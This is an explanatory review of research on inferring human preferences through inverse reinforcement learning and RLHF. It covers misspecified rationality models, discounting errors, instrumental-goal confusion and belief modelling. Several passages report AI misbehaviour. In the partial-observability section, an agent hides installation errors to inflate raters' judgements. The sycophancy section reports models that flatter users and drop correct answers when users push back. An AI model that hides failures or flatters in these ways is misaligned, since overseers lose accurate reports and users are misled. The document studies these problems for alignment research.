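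To make the AI's task as easy as they can, they assume it knows the environment and exactly what the person does in every state, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. It only has to split her policy into a planner and a reward.

Take a worker who climbs the stairs to her office every day although there is a lift. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Pair | Value of stairs | Value of lift | How she chooses | What would help her |
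|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Keeping the stairs open |
| Perverse, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Steering her to the lift |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs whatever they are worth | Nothing, since either will do |

Watching her in other buildings doesn't tell the first two pairs apart, because the two minus signs cancel in every building. The habit also fits if it is a rule that covers every building.

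Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward is. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Not knowing how rational an agent is creates a worse ambiguity than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of the usual ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, and observing an optimal agent in enough different environments removes much of the rest. Neither point helps when the agent's rationality is unknown.

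The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the AI must pick one of two routes for the worker, one worth 1, the highest possible reward, and the other worth −1, the lowest. A wrong pick loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever route she prefers, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

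### Why simple explanations don't single out the right one

Many different theories can fit the same data without limit, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that the worker is perverse looks needlessly complicated, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

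Their argument begins with a lower limit on the complexity of any compatible pair (p, R). A program can produce the policy from such a pair by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

They then build three pairs from the policy by adding only a few instructions. The first combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. The third negates this reward function and uses a planner that minimises immediate reward. If the shortest program for someone's policy were a million bits long, each pair might need a few hundred bits more. All three are therefore among the simplest explanations of that person's behaviour,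 but they are useless. The greedy pair, for example, implies that a person who loses her keys wanted to lose them.

A reasonable pair of planner and reward, one that matches human judgements about which choices are mistakes, would have to record those mistakes and their sizes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner needs such details. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So any particular way of splitting a policy into planner and reward reflects the views of whoever made the split, and the policy doesn't contain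 those views.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless pairs are close to the simplest if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture but don't prove that the reasonable pair is much more complex, and they support this with qualitative evidence. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity can't determine whether the worker likes the stairs or hates them, because reversing both signs turns any reasonable pair into a pair of about the same length.

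### What assumptions about psychology must supply

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. For example, nobody thinks the woman who lost her keys wanted to lose them. One reply to the theorem is that an AI could make the same assumptions about human psychology that people do, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since the theorem also applies to people, they infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions.

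These assumptions must include some information about rewards, such as which ones are likely before anyone has acted, and some about planners, such as what counts as roughly rational. For example, we can rule out the perverse worker if we assume that people don't consistently seek out what they hate. The indifferent worker becomes less likely if we assume that people usually care at least slightly how they spend their effort. Noisy rationality is a very strong assumption of this type because it fixes the planner completely and leaves only the reward to infer.

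More psychological data alone won't show what people prefer. If the worker says she loves the stairs, her statement is also behaviour that a perverse planner could produce. It is evidence of her preferences only if the AI assumes that people are fairly honest and accurate about themselves. Similarly, a psychologist might find that people who sigh after a choice tend to choose differently next time, but calling the second choice better requires a further judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be.

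Many approaches are possible between assuming noisy rationality and assuming nothing. A program could, for example, learn people's biases from their behaviour on many similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that researchers who tried this in 2019 concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

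### When the assumed planner is wrong

An AI can misinterpret procrastination if it assumes the wrong model of how people plan. Economists often explain procrastination by hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, so the first day of waiting reduces the value by a larger proportion than any later day. With a constant discount factor, each day would reduce it by the same proportion.

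Suppose that k is 1, and that a tedious task gives Alice a reward of −1 on the day she does it and 2.5 a day later. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. So she plans to work tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and postpones again. On the last day before the deadline, she must choose between 0.25 and nothing, so she finally does the task. With an ordinary discount factor, she would never postpone a task worth doing, because delay would reduce its value.

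In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans tested two inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) models on a simulated person, Alice, who had nine days to do a task and did it on the last day. One model assumed that she was noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished, its estimate of how much she valued finishing returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed her behavior over all nine days to noise. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

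Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour may not prevent this sort of mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in how it represents her plan could reduce its accuracy to below 99%. They answer the objection that the way she works would reveal the goal by noting that better explanations don't always predict better. For example, simple models of word sequences had long predicted text better than models based on grammar.

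They also point out that a wrong model of the available actions distorts the inferred values. If an AI wrongly thinks that someone could have taken an action, it may conclude that she strongly wanted to avoid it.

A wrong assumption about how a person plans can harm reward inference more than the person's irrationality does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a robot that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed noisy rationality. When the robot knew the type of irrationality, some types made the person's reward harder to infer and others made it easier. These effects were small compared with the harm from wrongly assuming noisy rationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for her to take into account. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the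 nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

### Why more data doesn't correct a systematic error

Systematic errors shift the average, so they don't cancel out over many observations as random errors tend to. Suppose a second worker values the stairs 0.5 more than the lift. The lift doors open right beside her desk, and although she doesn't care where the doors are, this draws her to the lift as strongly as an extra 1.5 of value would. If she is otherwise noisily rational with β = 1, she takes the stairs 27% of the time.

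An AI that knows nothing about the pull of the doors will conclude that she values the lift more, by 1. The standard error of its estimate is about 0.23 after 100 trips and about 0.02 after 10,000, so the extra data make the AI more certain of an answer with the wrong sign. In general, a learner of this type settles on the θ that brings its assumed model closest to the person's real choice frequencies. If the model is wrong, that θ may differ from the person's true θ.

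Choosing better situations to observe helps only partly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that picks the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily optimal with a known level of noise. Under these assumptions, after an initial phase, regret in the hardest available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In their tests, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. But if the expert doesn't fit the assumed model, the guarantee includes an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behavior. More demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the reward but not this error.

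### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much error reward inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this for environments with finitely many states and actions, assuming that every state is reachable and that the algorithm learns the person's policy exactly. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 between a reward function and its negative. A model tolerates a given deviation if every reward function the algorithm could infer is within a chosen distance of the true one.

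The noisily rational model is robust to any error in β. If a person's β is 1 and the algorithm assumes 2, it infers rewards half as large as hers, but these rank all policies in the same order. Villin and colleagues count a wrong noise level as a source of error because their measure also scores policies higher for randomness, so the size of the rewards matters. Apart from errors in β, the model is robust only to behavior that a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function would show.

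The strictly optimal model tolerates even less. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, some reward functions have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently, so the algorithm can't tell these functions apart even when the person is optimal. If the permitted distance is small enough, the model therefore tolerates no deviation.

Both models are very sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose the algorithm assumes γ = 0.91 but the person's γ is 0.9. Imagine a reward function that includes 910 for entering a certain room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 910, so the two terms cancel. Adding them to a reward function doesn't change the behaviour the algorithm predicts, so the data can't rule out a reward function that includes them. But at the person's γ of 0.9, the penalty is discounted to only 900, and each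 visit to the room appears to be worth 10. If her real rewards are around 1, the inferred reward function ranks policies mostly by how often they visit the room.

Larger payments produce the same problem with a smaller difference in γ. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the two discount factors are, the model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is a very large error. The theorem requires only that actions affect what happens next and that offsetting payments of this kind don't affect the modelled behaviour. A similar theorem holds if the algorithm is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. They leave open whether an equivalent holds for hyperbolic discounting, so their theorem doesn't cover Alice.

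Small changes in choice frequencies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If one person picks the stairs 50.25% of the time and another 49.75%, they behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward in a model, and the candidates include every reward function of some fixed size, then no bound below 1 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed under small changes in behaviour. The practical harm may be modest, since a person who is nearly indifferent loses little when an AI gets her preference backwards. The harm is greater for someone who chooses so erratically that her strong preferences barely affect how often she picks each option.

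These are worst-case results, and a designer might reasonably exclude reward functions with huge offsetting rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of the problems. The designer must then make sure the person's true reward function is still among them.

### When better models do give better answers

Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study algorithms that choose the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the model of the person by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of the person's actions. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

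They show that for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there could be a person who is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

The construction is artificial, though, because the imagined person's bias has to match the particular actions that happened to be recorded, and real biases don't. Suppose the record contains a steering angle of 0.37. She is far more likely than the model predicts to choose angles extremely close to 0.37, but no more likely than it predicts to choose 0.38.

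To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that the data would single out the true θ if the model were correct. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has started to lose its appeal as θ increases can't become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't turn her towards vanilla. Under these assumptions:

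expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so work on better human models is worthwhile.

They also bound the divergence for short-sighted people, whose discount factor is lower than the model assumes. The bound shrinks to zero as the two factors converge, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9, while a model that chose among the four actions at random would have a divergence of no more than 1.4.

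This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that any difference in γ could be disastrous. The disagreement comes from the assumption that the data single out one θ, which means the candidates can't include two reward functions that differ only by added rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. They also consider squared distance a poor measure, since doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing what the person wants. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound there could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

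Their experiments support the optimistic view in a narrow setting. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The unknown reward parameter, θ, was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then changed the algorithm's assumptions about the player in steps, from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation model. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumptions became more accurate. But the unknown reward was a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's results depend on.

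### Setting a limit on a person's mistakes

Some recent work avoids modelling the planner in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which someone sets a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator's shortfall is within her limit. If several demonstrators share a reward, it keeps only the functions that meet this condition for all of them.

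For example, suppose the values of the stairs and the lift are at least zero and add up to 1. One worker takes the stairs 80% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.2 on her shortfall. If the lift were the better option, her shortfall would be 0.8 times the difference in value, so the stairs must be worth at least 0.375. Another worker takes the stairs 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.05, which raises the minimum to about 0.474. The algorithm can calculate these minimums without assuming that either worker is noisily rational or modelling why they sometimes take the lift.

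Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits are never so strict that they exclude the true reward. A new demonstrator can then only narrow the set of remaining reward functions. The researchers prove that this set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would leave if some weighted mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and their limits are small. The set can also come this close when no demonstrator is nearly optimal if, for every badly wrong reward function, some demonstrator has a limit tight enough to exclude it. Under the first condition, the researchers construct data on which a standard estimator based on noisy rationality keeps a fixed error however small their own bound becomes.

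This method can never rule out a useless reward that values the stairs and the lift equally, because nobody's shortfall would then exceed her limit. The method therefore needs additional rules for choosing among the remaining rewards. The limits themselves are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A modest limit excludes the perverse worker, whose shortfall is as large as possible. But a worker's behaviour doesn't reveal what her limit should be, and if it is too strict, the algorithm may discard the true reward.

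### Testing for a bias by intervening

An AI could also act and see how the person reacts. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when this reveals a bias that watching alone can't. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. She responds sensibly to what she perceives, but a bias distorts her perception of the outcomes. The AI sees her choices, but not the outcomes or her perception of them.

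In the simplest case the distortion is constant. Suppose a user recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to her to work 60% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does work 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching can distinguish the two users if they start with the same beliefs and both choose by Thompson sampling. A person using this rule draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. In simulations, classifiers trained on the users' choices did no better than chance at distinguishing them.

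Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The surer she is that an option is good, the more likely she is to perceive a failure as a success. She can become stuck with a bad option forever, and in one simulation her regret after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of an unbiased user. The AI can detect the bias by making her favourite option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user would give it up and a biased one would keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures is enough to identify the bias with arbitrarily small error, if the user is confident enough in the option at the start. Their formula gave 260 failures as sufficient, but in simulation 16 were enough to separate the two types well.

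The same test can miss a constant distortion. If a user overlooks some successes but always recognises failures, forced failures affect her exactly as they would if she were unbiased. Whether observation alone can reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

The test would also be hard to use on real people. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and damage their trust, and they think developers should be strictly forbidden from fabricating outcomes. A gentler version, which waits for the user to choose the option herself, took 27 rounds but gave unbiased users about 40% fewer failures.

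Interventions don't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because it holds even if the AI knows exactly what a person would do in every state, including after 16 failures. Biechy and colleagues can identify the bias because they assume that the user is one of two types and that both types care only about success. A user who kept returning to a failing option because she enjoyed using it would look biased.

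## When people judge from mistaken or incomplete beliefs

If someone who prefers tea presses the coffee button because she wrongly thinks the tea has run out, an AI system that assumes her beliefs are true will conclude that she prefers coffee. A system can also misjudge people's preferences when its data leave out their circumstances. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, warns that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after.

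### How a belief gets into the reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike them and eat them only because she believes they are healthier, and then the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. In that case, health is her terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to health. Every instrumental goal depends on a belief that the means will lead to the end.

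RLHF often asks people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The standard model assumes that they compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each clip. But people also think about what would happen next. Someone judging clips of chess will usually favour the one in which the agent captures the queen, because she expects it to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose that people compare bootstrapped returns:

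bootstrapped return = rewards within the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's estimate of the reward still to come, and it may be wrong. A learner that assumes partial returns does not model V separately, so it includes V in the reward it infers and treats capturing queens as good in itself.

Marklund and colleagues prove this for clips that last a single step and begin in the same state. The reward for the shared starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on V in the two final states. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the standard method learns a reward function equal to V plus a constant. From longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and V. The proof assumes that V is accurate, so the mistake occurs even if the person's beliefs about the future are correct.

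### A small confusion with a large cost

One might expect this to be harmless, or even useful, since the agent gets credit for making progress. Marklund and colleagues answer with an environment that has only three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works with probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
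| Terminal goal | M | Return to the common state |

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 99 per round, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, which is 5. The terminal goal's reward is still twenty times as large, but a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there, so a seemingly minor error produces the worst possible policy.

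In the general result, the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and V. For any fixed weight on V, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a weight of about 2% is enough. If the method learns only V, as it does from single-step comparisons, the agent gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.01. The trip is worth making only if M is above 1, so the agent gets stuck in almost every case where the goal is worth reaching.

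Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the confusion severe. First, the agent can't often visit the states with high reward. Second, it can often visit some states that have high V but a true reward well below average. Without the first condition, the confusion would be harmless in this example. If ε were 1, a round would take three steps and score 35 per step under the same faulty reward, so the agent would keep going to the terminal goal.

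Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key and then completes the level, which ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the reward function scored that position highly. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment try to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward credits short periods of resistance, and cured patients stop coming, the AI therapist scores best by never moving patients past the short periods. The provider would probably notice and correct this, but the next version might pursue another intermediate step. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, so it is unknown how often real tasks meet both conditions.

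### Feedback on work the rater can't fully see

A rater can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. Much of an AI assistant's work happens in places that she never checks, such as web pages and long log files. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the result by its expected return under that belief:

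apparent return of s = Σ B(s′ | what she sees of s) × G(s′)

Here s is what really happened, and the sum runs over everything that might have happened. B is the probability the rater gives each possibility, and G is that possibility's true return. They prove that if the same events always look the same to her, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest apparent return.

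Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a suppressed error −6, and no attempt 0. An empty log could mean a suppressed failure or no attempt. A trusting rater gives a suppressed failure a probability of 10%, so she values an empty log at −0.6. If installation succeeds half the time, an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and she values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth 0 on average, but she values it at 2.7, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the trained policy looks better than the best policy and makes the rater overestimate results by more than the best policy does. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

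A suspicious rater causes a different problem. If she thinks an empty log means a suppressed failure 90% of the time, she values that log at −5.4, and the agent no longer gains by suppressing errors. Now suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should skip it, because skipping is worth 0 and an honest attempt is worth −3.9 on average. But this rater values skipping at −5.4, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent accepts a real loss to keep the rater from underestimating it. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how hard he worked last week and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

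Their main theorem is that if the rater's partial view leads RLHF to a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policies don't look best to her, then the RLHF policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same applies to direct preference optimisation. Apart from her limited view, the rater in this model makes only random errors in her choices, and real raters are probably worse.

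### When modelling the rater's beliefs helps

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could apply her rating to the behaviour she thought she saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give an example from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for their belief that the hand was holding the ball could correctly infer that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

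Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer her return function, because each rating reflects only an average over what she thinks may have happened. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose she considers the two equally likely when she sees that log. Adding 10 to her return for success with suppression and subtracting 10 from her return for success without it would then leave the predicted ratings unchanged, but an agent trained on the altered return function would suppress errors.

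Lang and colleagues prove that this is the only type of uncertainty left. The ratings determine the return function up to an added constant and a set of possible changes called the ambiguity. These are the changes that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under every belief the rater might form. If there are no such changes, the ratings determine the best policy, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Otherwise, even a learner with a correct model of the rater's beliefs can choose a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

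Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the ambiguity still led it to suppress errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck.

Developers also can't realistically specify a rater's probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré suggest modelling her beliefs about features instead, such as whether a program is fast and whether it is correct. Her score is then a weighted sum of how strongly she thinks each feature is present. Developers can recover all the weights if her beliefs about different examples vary in enough ways. If she assumes that every fast program is correct and every slow one isn't, developers can learn only the combined weight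 of the two features from her ratings.

The developers' model of her beliefs doesn't have to be exact either. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model but haven't tested the idea.

### Comparing each option with the best available

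Another response is to change the assumption about what people compare. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. One two-step clip shows it walking towards the goal and another shows it walking away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent, which seems unlikely. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best available. If actions have predictable results:

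regret = V\*(first state) − (rewards within the clip + V\*(final state))

V\* is the reward still to come if the agent acts optimally. The clip in which the agent walks towards the goal has zero regret. The other clip has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to return. When chance affects the results, regret still depends only on the decision, so buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one.

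Comparisons based on regret also contain more information than those based on partial return. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change how the partial returns of two equally long clips compare. But if the reward for each step was -1, it is now 1, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right set of best policies, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

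To see which model fits real people, they recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and most moves subtracted a small amount. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured prediction error by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Random guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a person made. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Learning with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both models did well with many.

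The experiment provides little evidence about mistaken beliefs, because the participants had learned the rules and passed a test on them. Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret model works only if people's beliefs are correct. They imagine a rater who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly thinks that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A learning algorithm that uses the real layout and treats her as knowing it will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

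*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines another mistake, in which developers assume people compare partial return when they really compare regret. The developers then learn a score that is each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. This is less dangerous than mistaking V for reward. In the three-state example with M at 100, an agent would score −1.97 for each step it stayed at the instrumental goal and 0 if it kept moving, so it wouldn't get stuck there. Maximising the exact advantage preserves the best policies in general, but Marklund and colleagues note that agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in tests.

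In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox applies this to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since later replies matter too, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the effects on later turns. The advantage interpretation assumes that annotators can foresee where a conversation will lead.

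### Flattery in current models

A rater who is wrong about a fact will tend to score an answer that agrees with her as more accurate. She may also score it higher because she enjoys being agreed with. Both tendencies would teach a model to flatter, but only the first comes from a mistaken belief.

There is good evidence that deployed models flatter people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people rated flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would reinforce flattery.

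Whether sycophancy misleads people is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and giving money away. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart. On tasks with correct answers, using the AI also improved accuracy slightly.

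Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to users expecting some flattery and allowing for it. When the researchers instructed the AI to flatter more, people's choices converged less, but were still no further apart than without AI. Participants also found this version less useful and enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the 2025 study. Perhaps people like some flattery but not more than they are used to. The ordinary version was about as flattering as the average of 102 other models, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no increase in flattery over time.

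*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the flattery in three small open model families was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers. The study used versions that developers had released from each stage of training. It measured how often the models abandoned correct answers when users objected, agreed with users' stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. The finished models gave up correct answers 43 to 68% of the time. Researchers have often blamed flattery on training with human preferences, but that training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 82 to 93%, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

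This weakens the simple explanation but doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. In all three families, the answers marked as better in the preference data were on average more flattering than those marked as worse, as measured from the models' internal activity. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so approval may have had an earlier, indirect effect. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure this effect, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

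Flattering a rater also differs from making her think work is better than it is. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment in which models trained with RLHF misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers to questions and programming tasks. This is closer to deceptive inflation than flattery is, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

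If a person's beliefs distort the inferred reward, a learner could try to infer both the beliefs and the reward, but this is difficult. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Suppose one driver in such data always takes a 30-minute back road instead of a 20-minute motorway. She may dislike motorways enough to drive up to 15 extra minutes to avoid them. Or she may care only about time and wrongly believe that the motorway takes 35 minutes. She would take the back road in either case, so the learner can't tell from her choice which explanation is right.

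More records of the same choice can't separate a person's reward from her beliefs, just as behaviour alone can't separate her reward from her irrationality. Methods that infer both reward and beliefs therefore need another kind of data.

One way to learn a person's beliefs is to watch her do tasks in which her aim is known. If someone pays the driver only to arrive as soon as possible and she still takes the back road, she must think it is faster. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) turns this idea into a method. The method first uses training tasks with known rewards to learn how a user thinks her actions affect the world, and then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks. It requires that the user adopt the stated goal during training and that her beliefs stay the same afterwards.

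A person's beliefs can also be inferred from a record of what was true each time they chose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes unlimited records of the true state and the person's action in several environments. If it rains on half of all days, and a person takes an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, then it is raining on 80% of the days when she takes it. The method therefore treats her as believing, whenever she takes the umbrella, that the chance of rain is 80%. This matches her real belief only if she draws correct conclusions from what she sees, so the method suits people who lack information better than people who are mistaken.

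Comparisons of clips can also separate the two, if the reward and V are fitted together, as Marklund and Van Roy do. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the person's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Comparisons between clips that end in different states then reveal V. For the rater with the treasure, the method would learn a small negative reward for every step and a high V at the left edge, so her false belief would affect V but not the reward. The AI system can then pursue her reward using its own, correct map.

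They prove that if a reward and V reproduce all her choices between clips, they give a reward function that ranks complete futures as she does. The proof assumes that she imagines every clip continuing according to one fixed picture of the world and of the agent's behaviour, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. It also requires comparisons between clips with many different lengths and endings. The single-step comparisons that make the standard method learn V alone wouldn't be enough.

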